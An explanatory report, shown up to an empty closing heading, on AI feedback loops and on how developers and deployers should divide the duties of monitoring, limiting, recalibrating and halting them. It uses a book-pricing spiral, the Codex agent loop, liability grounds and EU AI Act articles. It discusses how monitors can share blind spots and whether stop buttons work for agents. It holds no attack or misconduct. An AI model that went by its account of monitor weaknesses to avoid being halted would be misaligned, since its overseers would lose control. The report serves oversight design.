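# Who must supervise and stop AI feedback loops: dividing the duties between developers and deployers

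## Feedback loops, the firms that run them and the four duties

An AI feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's outputs change the inputs, data or surroundings that the system later responds to. For example, a bank's credit model sets interest rates, the rates affect who defaults, and the defaults go into the data for the bank's next model. A coding agent edits a file, reads it back and chooses its next edit based on what it finds. Such loops are a normal part of running AI systems, and some are useful. But an error inside a loop returns as input, and in some loops it grows with each cycle.

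To keep such a loop under control, somebody has to measure what the running system does (monitoring), set limits on it in advance (limiting), adjust or retrain it while it is in service (recalibration) and stop it if necessary (halting). These four duties often fall to different firms, because one company may train the underlying model, another build a product on it, and a third use the product on its own customers or accounts. Regulators, contract drafters and risk officers have to settle which firm owes which duty. The answer depends on how the loop works and which parts of it each firm can see and change.

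### Open and closed loops

The vocabulary of feedback loops comes from control engineering. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary on the companion site to a control textbook, defines feedback as two or more dynamical systems connected so that each influences the other. The combined system is closed-loop if they are connected in a cycle and open-loop if the cycle is broken. A bank's credit model is closed-loop, while a weather forecast is close to open-loop because it doesn't affect whether it rains.

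Retraining on new data closes a feedback loop only if the model's decisions affect that data. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* that a model which retrains on every new case, whatever it decided about that case, is an open-loop system with a memory.

Standard supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, assumes the open-loop case: the cases the model will meet come from the same fixed distribution as the cases it trained on. Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, give the closed-loop alternative in one formula. Write θ for the model's parameters, ℓ for its loss (how wrong it is on a single case z) and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises once people are using the model. The model's "performative risk" is then

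PR(θ) = E_{z ~ D(θ)} [ ℓ(z; θ) ]

or, in words, its average loss over cases that the model itself helped to produce. The θ appears twice, and ordinary testing deals with only one of the two. A developer who tests before release averages over old cases. D(θ) does not exist until somebody deploys the model, so the developer can simulate it but cannot measure it. The deployer can measure it, and often has no way to change θ.

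### Where a decision comes back in

Pagan and Baumann's group treat an automated decision as a pipeline. A person enters the sample, the person's real characteristics are recorded as features, a model turns the features into a prediction, the prediction leads to a decision, and an outcome eventually follows. They sort feedback loops into five types by which part of the pipeline the decision changes, and they checked the scheme against 24 recent papers.

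A *sampling* loop changes who appears in the data. For example, speech recognition works worse for non-native speakers, so some of them give up on it, and the product then collects recordings mostly from native speakers. This loop is hard to detect from the product's own data because people who have left don't generate any. In an *individual* loop, the decision changes the person, as when a news recommender shifts the opinions of the people who read what it promotes. A *feature* loop changes only the person's record. For example, a borrower's credit score goes up after they repay a loan.

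A *model* loop arises from missing data. A lender sees repayment only for the applicants it accepted, so its next model trains on those applicants alone. Predictive policing has the same gap, since police record crime where they patrol. In an *outcome* loop, the decision changes the event the model was predicting. For example, a lender charges a risky applicant more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely.

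One lending system can contain all five feedback loops at once. People who know the lending rule can also exploit it, for instance by opening several credit lines to appear more creditworthy. Pagan and colleagues class this as an adversarial feature loop.

It also matters whether a loop makes its predictions come true or prevents them from coming true. Fybish and Susnjak contrast two hospital models. One predicts that a patient will probably die, the clinical team responds by moving from life-saving to supportive care, and the patient dies. The other predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, staff arrange follow-up care, and the patient stays well. The first prediction counts as correct and the second as wrong, so the dangerous model scores higher on accuracy. Whoever monitors a closed loop needs to know what people did with the predictions as well as whether they came true.

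### Agents, and loops between different owners

All five types assume a system that makes one decision about one case. An AI agent, a system built on a language model that plans and calls tools over many steps, runs a tighter loop within a single task. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the one inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The agent program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request.
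2. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder.
3. If it is a tool call, the program executes it and appends the result to the prompt.
4. The program queries the model again with the longer prompt, and so on until the model returns a message instead of a tool call.

An error can spread through this loop in the prompt or in the computer's files. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, so the model receives a misleading tool result again on every later call, at least until the program condenses the conversation to save space. The agent's tool calls also change files that it will read again later. The error can spread without any retraining, and according to Bolin, one request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

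Other loops run through systems that belong to different people. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, calls these "hidden feedback loops", in which two systems influence each other indirectly, through the world. Its example is a pair of stock-prediction models at two investment companies, where a bug in one changes what the other buys. The paper also describes "undeclared consumers", systems that take a model's output as their input without the model's owner knowing.

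AI agents make such chains easier to build. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives a supply-chain example in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). One agent hallucinates an inventory figure, and downstream agents order far too much or too little stock. If the excess orders then feed into the next inventory estimate, the chain becomes a loop.

### Loop gain and the $23 million book

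Whether an error grows depends on the loop gain, the factor by which one cycle multiplies the error. With a constant gain g, an error of size d becomes g × d after one cycle and gⁿ × d after n cycles. The error grows exponentially if g is above 1 and dies away if g is below 1.

A 2011 case involving two pricing rules and no machine learning shows this clearly. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how a member of a Berkeley biology lab went to buy a second copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen reloaded the page over the following days and worked out the rules from the prices. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589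 times profnath's.

Each rule makes some commercial sense on its own. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper than every other seller. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own the book and charged enough to buy profnath's copy if an order came in. But the two factors multiply to 1.2684, so each round raised both prices by nearly 27%, and they doubled about every three rounds.

The recorded prices indicate that ten cycles passed between the lab's discovery and the peak. If the cheaper copy was priced at $1,730,045.91 on the first day, the more expensive one was priced at about $2.198 million. Multiplying that price by 1.2684 ten times gives a figure within $40 of the recorded peak of $23,698,655.93, and rounding in the two factors could account for the difference.

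Nobody recorded the start of the price climb. On April 19, the day after the peak, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed, dropping to $134.97. If the climb had begun from about $134.97, it took roughly 51 cycles, or some seven weeks at one cycle a day. Starting from $35.54, the price of the cheapest used copy, would add only five or six cycles. About four fifths of the cycles were already over by the time the prices looked absurd to an outsider.

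The ending bears on who should supervise, because an intervention on one side was enough to bring both prices down. Bordeebook's new price was still 1.27059 times profnath's, so Bordeebook's rule had not changed. Neither seller could have found the danger by inspecting its own rule, since the two rules together drove the prices up. But either could have put a ceiling on its own price. Eisen remarks that the algorithms had no built-in sanity check.

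### Loops that need no halt

Many loops are designed to have a gain below 1. A thermostat measures the room's temperature, compares it with the setting and heats accordingly, so any deviation shrinks. Cruise control does the same for a car's speed. Switching off such a loop also removes the correction.

In machine learning, too, a feedback loop can reduce bias. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender that initially underestimated one group's interest in an item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each recommendation produced new data on what people in that group clicked on, which improved the estimates, and after 50,000 steps the bias was close to zero. A supervisor who stopped the loop at the start as a precaution would have left the bias uncorrected.

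The same paper warns against sorting loops into amplifying ("positive") and dampening ("negative") ones and worrying only about the first kind. Amplifying feedback guarantees instability only in linear systems; in others, something saturates and growth stops. Dampening feedback can still oscillate out of control. A system can also switch between the two as conditions change. The book case was unusual because its gain was constant and anyone could read it off a web page.

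A stable loop can still be a bad one. In another of their simulations, users who received no recommendation left the platform, and newcomers tended to resemble the users already there. One group shrank from 504 of the 1,000 users to 89 after 10,000 steps and stayed at that level. A monitor that looks only for runaway growth would not detect this loss, so the supervisor has to check where the loop is heading as well as whether it settles.

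### The chain of firms

An annex to IMDA's discussion paper *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (May 2026) has the most usable list of what each actor does and does not control. The paper came out of a working group of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community, some of them employed by OpenAI, Google and Meta. The table below condenses six of the annex's nine rows.

| Actor | Controls | Does not control |
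|---|---|---|
| Model developer (trains the language model) | Architecture, training data, safety tests, built-in guardrails, permitted uses | How others use, prompt or fine-tune the model |
| Tool provider (supplies what the agent can call, such as a payment or search service) | The tool's code, access controls, rate limits | When the agent calls the tool, and in what context |
| System provider (builds the agent and sells it) | Sequence of steps, standing instructions, choice of tools, features for human approval and observation | How the deployer uses and relies on the agent; the quality of the deployer's data |
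| Deployer (uses the agent in its own organisation) | Permissions to read, write or delete; extra guardrails; human oversight procedures | Design flaws in the system; outages of outside tools |
| User (gives the agent its tasks) | Goals and prompts; watching the work; approving proposed actions at set points | Design flaws in the system; outages of outside tools |
| Affected third party | Very little: may challenge a decision or seek a remedy | Every decision in the supply chain |

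IMDA describes the annex as a working document and its categories as archetypes. One company may fit several categories. For example, a deployer that builds its own agents is also a system provider. The remaining rows cover platforms for building agents and the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates an agent's steps.

The power to stop a feedback loop is spread unevenly along this chain. A model developer can cut off access if customers reach the model through its servers, but not once it has published the weights for download. Whoever runs the orchestration layer day to day, which may be the deployer's own staff or an outside contractor, has the clearest power to pause a workflow or roll it back. Responsibility for enforcing limits is also divided. In Codex, the restrictions on files and network access cover only the command-line tool that OpenAI supplies, and Bolin notes that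 tools from outside servers have to enforce their own.

The working group observed that model developers have the most influence over an agent's basic behaviour but know little about where it will be deployed, while firms closer to the user know the setting but can do less about the behaviour. IMDA adds that control may shift towards the developer for agents built on the most advanced models.

A supply chain links suppliers to their customers, but the book loop ran between two sellers that didn't supply each other. Profnath and bordeebook were both deployers, in the sense that each used a pricing rule on its own account. A map of the suppliers and users of profnath's system would omit bordeebook or list it as an affected third party, even though bordeebook's rule contributed most of the gain. Duties allocated only through supply contracts will therefore miss loops between firms with no such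 contract between them.

### The four duties

Monitoring, limiting, recalibrating and halting are duties in the sense of tasks a firm carries out, but "duty" also has a narrower legal meaning. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others. It is the first element of negligence, the civil wrong of causing harm by carelessness. According to IMDA, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell below the required standard, and that this failure caused a provable loss that is not too remote. Under Singapore law, whether the duty exists depends on whether the damage was reasonably foreseeable, how close the parties' relationship was, and policy considerations. Statute, contract or the duty of care may determine whether a firm had to carry out the four tasks, and the answer can differ among them.

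**Monitoring** means measuring a running system and its effects in order to notice when something is wrong. It needs no specific trigger and runs continuously or on a schedule from the day of release. It does not change the system. It requires staff, logging and access to data for as long as the system runs. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, divides the work into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The report covers only the AI system and whatever interacts with it directly, which is too narrow for a feedback loop because part of the loop lies outside that scope. It does list capturing feedback between humans and AI among the unsolved problems, and who should do the monitoring among the open questions.

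**Limiting** means setting a bound, before launch, on what a system may do. The bound takes effect when the system reaches it, without further judgement from anyone. For agents, *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists maximum turns, timeouts, retry limits, budgets and recursion limits, without which an agent can repeat its calls indefinitely. IMDA adds restrictions on which tools and outside systems an agent can reach, and human approval before high-stakes or irreversible steps. A limit caps the damage without changing the loop's gain. If the book's price began at $134.97, a $1,000 ceiling would have stopped the climb in the ninth round with both pricing rules unchanged. A limit can also block legitimate work, such as the sale of a rare book that really is worth $1,200.

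**Recalibration** means adjusting thresholds or retraining a model while the system is in service. Firms usually do it when monitoring shows that the system's behaviour has drifted, though some retrain on a fixed schedule. This is the duty that can change the gain itself. If bordeebook had cut its multiplier below about 1.0017, the spiral would have died out. Recalibration also has the least predictable side effects. Sculley and colleagues' principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything" means that a change to one input, setting or threshold can alter how a model uses all the rest. Even a correction can do harm, because a second model that has adapted to the first one's errors will perform worse when somebody fixes them without warning. Every recalibration therefore puts earlier test results in doubt, including those from tests that other firms in the chain carried out.

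**Halting** means stopping all or part of a running system. It is called for when harm is under way, or when signs of harm are serious enough that waiting for a repair would be worse than losing the service. A halt breaks the loop at once but doesn't repair the fault, which will still be there at restart. It also interrupts the service and may leave work half done. For example, a coding agent stopped midway may leave files that no longer work together. A halt's effectiveness depends on whether it leaves the system in a safe state, where it does no further harm. A loop that was holding something steady may not have such a state.

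Recalibration and halting usually depend on monitoring, so dividing these duties between firms can fail even when every firm does its part. A deployer may see losses mounting but be unable to retrain the model, while the developer could retrain it or withdraw access but cannot see the deployer's accounts. Giving the whole job to a person who watches everything does not solve this because, as IMDA concedes, continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale.

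## How to decide which firm should hold each duty

Often more than one firm could carry out a given duty, so whoever divides the duties needs grounds for choosing. Legal scholars and economists mostly use five: control over the system, knowledge of its risks, the lowest cost of prevention, benefit from its use, and ability to pay. These grounds often favour different firms. To help settle the choice, one can compare a firm's response time with the speed of the loop and calculate how much the firm's precaution adds to what other firms already do.

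This section uses one invented example throughout. A large retail chain licenses a pricing agent from a software vendor with a dozen employees, so the vendor is the system provider and the retailer is the deployer. The agent resets the retailer's prices every 15 minutes, day and night, in response to rivals' prices. One night it falls into a loop with a rival's software, as the two Amazon booksellers' pricing rules did. The loop has a gain of 1.27, so prices double in about 45 minutes.

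### Five grounds, and where they disagree

Most of these grounds appear in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), which the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies wrote for the European Commission. The report is about who should pay for damage, which is a separate question from who should act to prevent it, and some of the grounds suit one question much better than the other.

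Control is the obvious first criterion, because a firm can't limit or halt something it has no power over. The Expert Group would place strict liability (liability without proof of fault) on the "operator", meaning whoever controls the risk and benefits from the technology's operation. A technology may have both a frontend operator, which decides on its use, and a backend operator, which continuously defines its features and provides essential support. The group would then hold liable whichever has more control over the risk.

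If duties depend only on how much control a firm exercises, firms have a reason to control less. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) cites a warning that operators could avoid liability by failing to control their AI programs. Kolt prefers to consider each firm's ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it. On that view, a retailer that has an off switch but has never told anyone to use it still counts as able to prevent the harm.

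Assigning duties by what each firm knows has the same weakness. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that deployers may never hear about limitations the model developer already knows of. A firm can also plausibly claim ignorance if it monitors very little, and it creates evidence against itself if it monitors rigorously. It is therefore better to assign duties by what a firm could find out with reasonable effort, whether or not it has tried.

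In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) proposes that the deployer's duty of care grow with the information it receives from the developer. This rewards developers for informing their customers. It might also reward them for sending long warnings that nobody reads, so the information should count only if the deployer can act on it.

The economic basis for dividing the duties is the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle of the "cheapest cost avoider", which places liability on the party that can prevent the harm at the least expense. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, applies it to AI and argues that a developer can make a model easier to interpret for much less than all its users would together spend overseeing an opaque one. For example, if a vendor can build a safeguard once for $20,000 and each customer would otherwise spend $5,000 building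 its own, it is cheaper for the vendor to build it when there are more than four customers. The vendor's advantage shrinks if each customer needs a different safeguard.

Benefit and ability to pay are weaker grounds for deciding who should act. A firm may profit from a system or have plenty of money and still be unable to stop it. Benefits also spread beyond the developer and deployer. Herbosch cites a semi-autonomous car that reduces accidents for everyone, and suggests that insurance schemes or public subsidies might cover part of the cost of harm. The Expert Group considers compulsory insurance more suitable the more frequent or severe the harm is and the less likely the operator is to be able to compensate victims. Insurance allows a small firm to hold a duty even if it could not itself pay for the harm caused by a breach.

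The five grounds divide the two firms in the pricing example as follows.

| Ground | Firm it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Vendor for limits and recalibration; retailer for the halt | The vendor writes the pricing rules; the retailer can disconnect the agent from its shop |
| Knowledge | Both | The vendor knows how the agent reacts to rivals; the retailer knows what its goods are worth |
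| Lowest cost | Vendor, for a price cap | It builds the cap once for all its customers |
| Benefit | Mostly the retailer | It keeps the profit on sales; the vendor gets a licence fee |
| Ability to pay | Retailer | The vendor has a dozen employees |

Separating who acts from who pays removes much of the conflict. Control, knowledge and cost should determine who carries out the duty, while benefit and ability to pay should determine who funds it. For example, the vendor can build the cap and the retailer can pay for it through the licence fee.

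Some economists would expect the two firms to reach this bargain unaided, because the Coase theorem holds that parties who can bargain freely and at no cost will settle on the efficient arrangement, whoever the law initially holds liable. Herbosch doubts that this works for AI. Experiments have not adequately confirmed the theorem, and a deployer can't bargain well over risks that even the developer can't predict. The shoppers who paid the inflated prices also have no part in the negotiation. A regulator therefore has reason to intervene when most of the loss falls on outsiders.

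### Can the firm react in time?

A firm should hold a duty to react only if its response time is shorter than the time to harm, however strong the other reasons for choosing that firm. Response time is the time the firm needs to detect the fault, decide what to do and do it. Time to harm runs from the start of the fault to unacceptable damage.

In a loop with a constant gain, the time to harm follows from the gain. If g is the gain, c the length of a cycle and k the multiple at which the price becomes unacceptable, then

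time to harm = c × ln(k) / ln(g)

Suppose the retailer considers a doubled price unacceptable. With k = 2, g = 1.27 and c = 15 minutes, the formula gives 43.5 minutes. Prices change only when the agent reprices, so the price first more than doubles at the third repricing, in minute 45.

The table compares four arrangements at their slowest. It assumes that the vendor's software sends an alert after two consecutive rises of more than 20%, which takes 30 minutes.

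| Arrangement | Detect | Decide and act | Total | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer's staff check prices every hour | Up to 60 min | 15 min | Up to 75 min | No |
| Vendor's alert goes to the retailer's office, empty at night | 30 min | Until morning | Hours | No |
| Vendor's alert goes to its own engineer, who may pause the agent | 30 min | 10 min | 40 min | Yes |
| Vendor's cap rejects the price before publication | None | None | None | Yes |

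With the hourly check, prices could reach 3.3 times their starting level before anyone stopped the agent. The check would work only if it fell between minute 15, when the first rise appears, and minute 30, after which staff have too little time to act. If climbs start at random moments, a check would fall in that window about a quarter of the time. Staff would also have to recognise the problem at once, but the 27% rise after one cycle may look like an ordinary price change.

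The automatic alert is faster, but it covers only detection. It passes the test if somebody is awake to read it and has authority to pause the agent. Many contracts could easily require the vendor to send the alert without ensuring that anyone is there to act on it.

Another option is to slow the loop down. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) makes this point about nuclear sites, where a security system must detect, delay and defeat attackers. If nothing delays them, they may finish before even an excellent guard force arrives. In the pricing case, if no price could rise by more than 10% a day, prices would take over a week to double, and even a daily check would be fast enough. The vendor could also slow the loop by recalibrating the system. If it reduced the gain to 1.05, prices would take 3 hours and 45 minutes to double, and the retailer's hourly check would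 be fast enough.

If no firm can react in time, the duty has to be to set a limit in advance. An agent that repriced every minute at the original gain would double its prices in three minutes, and a firm couldn't rely on an on-call rota to catch that. Reed and colleagues reach a similar conclusion because AI agents are unpredictable. They argue that reviewing an agent's decisions afterwards can't be enough, and that a firm has to use technical means to restrict what the agent can do.

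### What each precaution adds

Several arrangements may pass the timing test, and cost can then decide between them. The usual tool is the Hand formula, named after the US judge Learned Hand, which courts use in negligence cases to judge whether somebody took reasonable care. Care is due when

B < P × L

where B is the cost (or "burden") of a precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. A 10% chance of losing $1 million, for example, justifies a precaution costing up to $100,000. That assumes the precaution removes the risk completely. If it only reduces the probability from 10% to 4%, it prevents $60,000 of expected loss and is worth no more than that.

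All three quantities are hard to estimate for AI, and Htin thinks B is the hardest. For instance, a hospital may use a model because it finds tumours from patterns that no doctor can see. If doctors must verify each finding, B is effectively infinite, because they can't do it. Htin proposes defining B as the cost of following recognised processes, such as a published risk-management standard, and estimating P from a central database of reported failures. An infinite B is also a sign that the wrong firm holds the duty.

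The drawbacks of a precaution include any benefits it removes. Herbosch observes that a deployer could in theory avoid all damage by checking every output by hand, but would then have little reason to use the system. Likewise, the drawbacks of a price cap include any legitimate sales it blocks.

The formula in this form considers one precaution by one firm. Herbosch points out that harm from AI agents often depends on the care of several parties at once, so each precaution has to be judged by what it adds to the others. Write V(1) for the expected loss that firm 1's precaution prevents alone, V(2) for the same figure for firm 2, and V(1,2) for what the two prevent together. If firm 2 is already taking its precaution, firm 1's is worth adding when

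B₁ < V(1,2) − V(2)

and the same holds for firm 2 with the numbers exchanged.

In the invented example, the vendor can build a price cap for $20,000 a year, or the retailer can spend $200,000 a year on a night shift to watch every repricing and switch the agent off.

| Precautions | Annual cost | Expected loss prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Vendor's cap | $20,000 | $300,000 | $280,000 |
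| Retailer's night shift | $200,000 | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| Both | $220,000 | $320,000 | $100,000 |

Taken alone, the night shift passes the ordinary Hand test because it costs $200,000 and prevents $250,000 of loss. A regulator who examined only the retailer would therefore require the night shift. But with the cap in place, the night shift prevents only another $20,000 of loss. The cap costs $20,000 and prevents another $70,000 of loss even with a night shift, so it is worth having either way. The efficient arrangement is therefore the cap alone.

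The retailer can therefore go without night staff because of the vendor's cap, as long as the cap exists and works, but the vendor can't omit the cap because the retailer has night staff. The retailer needs to be told whether the cap exists and works, and about any change. The result can still hold when the estimates are far off. If the other figures are right, the cap alone remains the best choice even if it prevents only $130,000 of loss instead of $300,000.

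Checking precautions one at a time can still lead to the wrong answer. Suppose the cap cost $100,000 and the retailer already had its night shift. Adding the cap would fail the test, because it would prevent only another $70,000 in harm. Dropping the night shift without adding the cap would also look wrong. Yet replacing the night shift with the cap would raise the net gain from $50,000 to $200,000. Whoever allocates the duties should therefore compare combinations of precautions, as in the table.

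The opposite problem arises when neither of two precautions works without the other. Suppose no cap is possible, an alert costs the vendor $10,000 and an on-call manager costs the retailer $40,000. Together they prevent $200,000 of loss, but the manager will sleep through the night unless an alert goes off, and nobody else would respond to it. As things stand, each firm can truthfully say that its own precaution would achieve nothing, so both will do nothing, although acting together would leave them $150,000 better off. Duties like these have to be assigned together.

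### When two firms share the same check

Making both firms responsible for the same check can catch fewer faults than making one firm responsible, because people who know that somebody else is also checking may check less carefully. Suppose a checker working alone catches 90% of faults and misses 10%. If two independent checkers each still catch 90%, both miss the same fault only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). But if each catches only 60%, the pair misses 16% (0.4 × 0.4), which is worse than one careful checker alone. With these numbers, adding the second checker helps only if each still catches more than about 68%.

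The political scientist Scott Sagan raised this problem after the September 11 attacks in 2001, when experts were urging the US government to put more guards at nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he warned that adding guards could make the facilities less secure. One reason is "social shirking", in which each guard relies on the others. A second is the common-mode error, a single fault that defeats every component at once. For example, hiring more guards increases the chance of hiring one who works for the attackers. A third is overcompensation, in which an organisation that feels safer takes greater risks.

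Common-mode errors matter a great deal in AI supervision because two firms may well rely on the same monitoring tool. Suppose the vendor and the retailer both use the vendor's dashboard, and it fails to show 5% of faults. Together they now miss about 6% of faults instead of 1%, and checking the dashboard more carefully would not reveal the missing 5%. Two automated monitors built on the same language model may also miss the same faults.

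It is unclear how strong shirking is in practice. In Sagan's illustration, as Bunn reports in his reply, a single guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards then stop 84% of attacks, five stop only 56% and six stop none. But if each new guard instead lowers the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, five guards stop about 92%, and the share stopped declines only slowly as more are added. If the reduction is 5%, the share climbs to nearly 100%. Bunn found no public data that would show which assumption is right.

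A simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supports part of Sagan's argument. In the conference version of the study, Ghaffarzadegan found that infiltration by insiders was enough to make extra guards counterproductive, while shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse. Because the model was built on Sagan's hypotheses, it can't show how large these effects are in real organisations. The 60% figure for the relaxed checkers is also only an illustration.

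There is a good case against relying on one firm, which would be a single point of failure. The vendor may go bankrupt, or the retailer's only trained employee may be on holiday. Bunn adds that larger teams can do things small ones can't. Nuclear weapons handlers, for example, follow a two-man rule so that nobody is ever alone with a weapon. Bunn also suggests that guards who expect to be outnumbered may run away, and would be more likely to stay if they had more colleagues.

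For most duties, a sensible compromise is to name one holder and one backup, who steps in if the holder fails to respond rather than repeating the holder's check. In the pricing example, the vendor's engineer would have five minutes to acknowledge an alert. If the engineer doesn't, the retailer's on-call manager would have another five minutes to disconnect the agent. With the 30 minutes for detection, the total is 40 minutes, which is inside the limit. The manager knows to act when no acknowledgement arrives, so neither person can assume that the other has already dealt with the alert.

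Proposals to have both firms monitor can follow the same principle. The Expert Group would have operators monitor the system they run and producers monitor their products after release. Htin also wants developers and deployers to share monitoring and failure reporting. Firms that share these duties are less likely to shirk if each watches something different. For example, the retailer could watch its own prices while the vendor compares patterns across all its customers.

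Firms can also measure whether their checkers have relaxed. Bunn describes exercises in which mock attackers try to break into US nuclear sites, and recommends using them to study how the number of guards affects performance. These exercises are less realistic because the guards know when to expect them. A vendor could plant false price spikes in a test copy of the feed without warning the checkers, and count how many they catch.

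### Writing the allocation down

An allocation is useful in an emergency only if people can find their own duties in it. A table with one row per duty for each loop is enough. The "loop" column describes the whole cycle, including outsiders such as the rival whose software responds to the retailer's prices, because they affect the gain even though the contract can't bind them. "Holder" and "backup" each name one firm and a role within it. "Trigger" is an observable event, such as two consecutive rises of more than 20%, because "unusual behaviour" leaves too much room for argument in an emergency. "Deadline" is the latest time by which the holder must finish, set early enough that the backup still has time to act.

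In the pricing example, the vendor's engineering lead would hold the limiting duty, using a ceiling that the retailer supplies for each product. The backup would be the retailer's checkout team, whose own software refuses any price above the ceiling. The trigger would be a proposed price above the ceiling, and the deadline would be the moment before that price is published. If no firm can meet the time in the deadline column, a limit has to replace the duty in that row.

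| Loop | Duty | Holder | Backup | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Monitoring | | | | |
| | Limiting | | | | |
| | Recalibrating | | | | |
| | Halting | | | | |

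## What AI laws already require of developers and deployers

Existing laws already assign some of these duties. The European Union's 2024 AI Act goes furthest. It gives one set of duties to the system provider, which it calls the "provider", and another to the deployer. Both must monitor the system, and each must stop it in certain circumstances. Most of these duties don't apply until December 2027. The United States has no comparable federal statute. Korea and China have powers to stop AI services but divide the other duties between firms less precisely.

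### Which systems the EU Act covers, and from when

The Act's supervision duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one (Annex I). It can also qualify because its provider intends it for a use in one of eight sensitive areas (Annex III). The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists exam scoring, CV-sorting and credit scoring among its examples.

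A bank's credit model is therefore high-risk, but the retailer's pricing agent is not, because Annex III doesn't cover the pricing of ordinary goods. Most news recommenders and coding agents also fall outside it, so a feedback loop can do a lot of damage without coming under these rules.

AI agents are harder to classify because they have so many possible uses. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft Commission guidelines under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the same materials show that such a use is feasible and foreseeable. A vendor that advertised an office agent for "any HR task" could not avoid the high-risk classification by adding a line that forbids CV-sorting.

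The start dates come from an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, it moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for Annex I systems from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. This was mainly because firms had no finished technical standards to comply with. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

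According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an Annex III system already on the market on 2 December 2027 comes under the rules only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This exemption makes more sense for a static product than for a feedback loop. A credit model left unmodified since 2027 can still get worse, because its own decisions have changed who applies and who defaults.

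### The duties in order

For a high-risk system, the Act's duties follow the life of the product.

| Article | Who acts | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee and interrupt it | Before release |
| 13 | Provider | Describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use | Before release |
| 26(1)–(2) | Deployer | Follow the instructions; assign competent people to oversight | Throughout use |
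| 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor; if there is reason to consider that the system presents a risk, inform others and suspend use | "Without undue delay" |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs | At least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance | Throughout the system's lifetime |
| 20 | Provider | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaches the Act | "Immediately" |
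| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authority | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for the widest harms |
| 73(8) | Authority | Take appropriate measures | 7 days after the report |
| 79 | Authority | Evaluate a risky system and order correction, withdrawal or recall | At most 15 working days for the firm to comply |

### Designing for oversight

Article 14, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lets the provider build an oversight measure into the system, identify one that is "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer", or do both. Whichever the provider chooses, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output and interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The interruption must bring the system to "a halt in a safe state".

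The Act does not define a safe state, as the legal scholar Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop*, a study of legal powers to halt running systems. For a bank's credit model, it might mean having loan officers approve loans again. That requires loan officers who still know how to do so, which only the bank can ensure. Whether the provider can meet its design duty therefore depends partly on the deployer's staffing.

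Article 14 provides for stop buttons but not for spending caps, maximum numbers of steps or similar limits. The closest text is Recital 73 in the preamble, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, which calls for "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself", where appropriate. A recital helps courts interpret the Act but creates no duty. A provider could include a price cap or a ceiling on loan sizes among its Article 14 measures, and should do so for a fast loop, but the wording doesn't require it.

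The Act requires two people to check a result in one case, when a system identifies somebody from biometric data. The deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Separate checks matter because of Sagan's worry that each guard relies on the others. A second person who sees the first one's verdict and just signs off would not satisfy the requirement.

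Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that Article 14 can work for AI agents. The article relies on a person being able to follow what the system is doing in real time, and on somebody being able to halt or reverse its actions. An automatic kill switch needs triggers that its designer thought of in advance, and an agent may fail in ways nobody foresaw. A rollback needs an earlier state to return to, which may not exist once the agent has sent emails or paid invoices. System providers also depend on the model developer for information about the model's behaviour, and the Act's disclosure rules are not detailed enough to guarantee that they get it. These are good objections to relying on a stop button, but they are weaker against limits that prevent an agent from sending a payment in the first place.

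### What the deployer has to do

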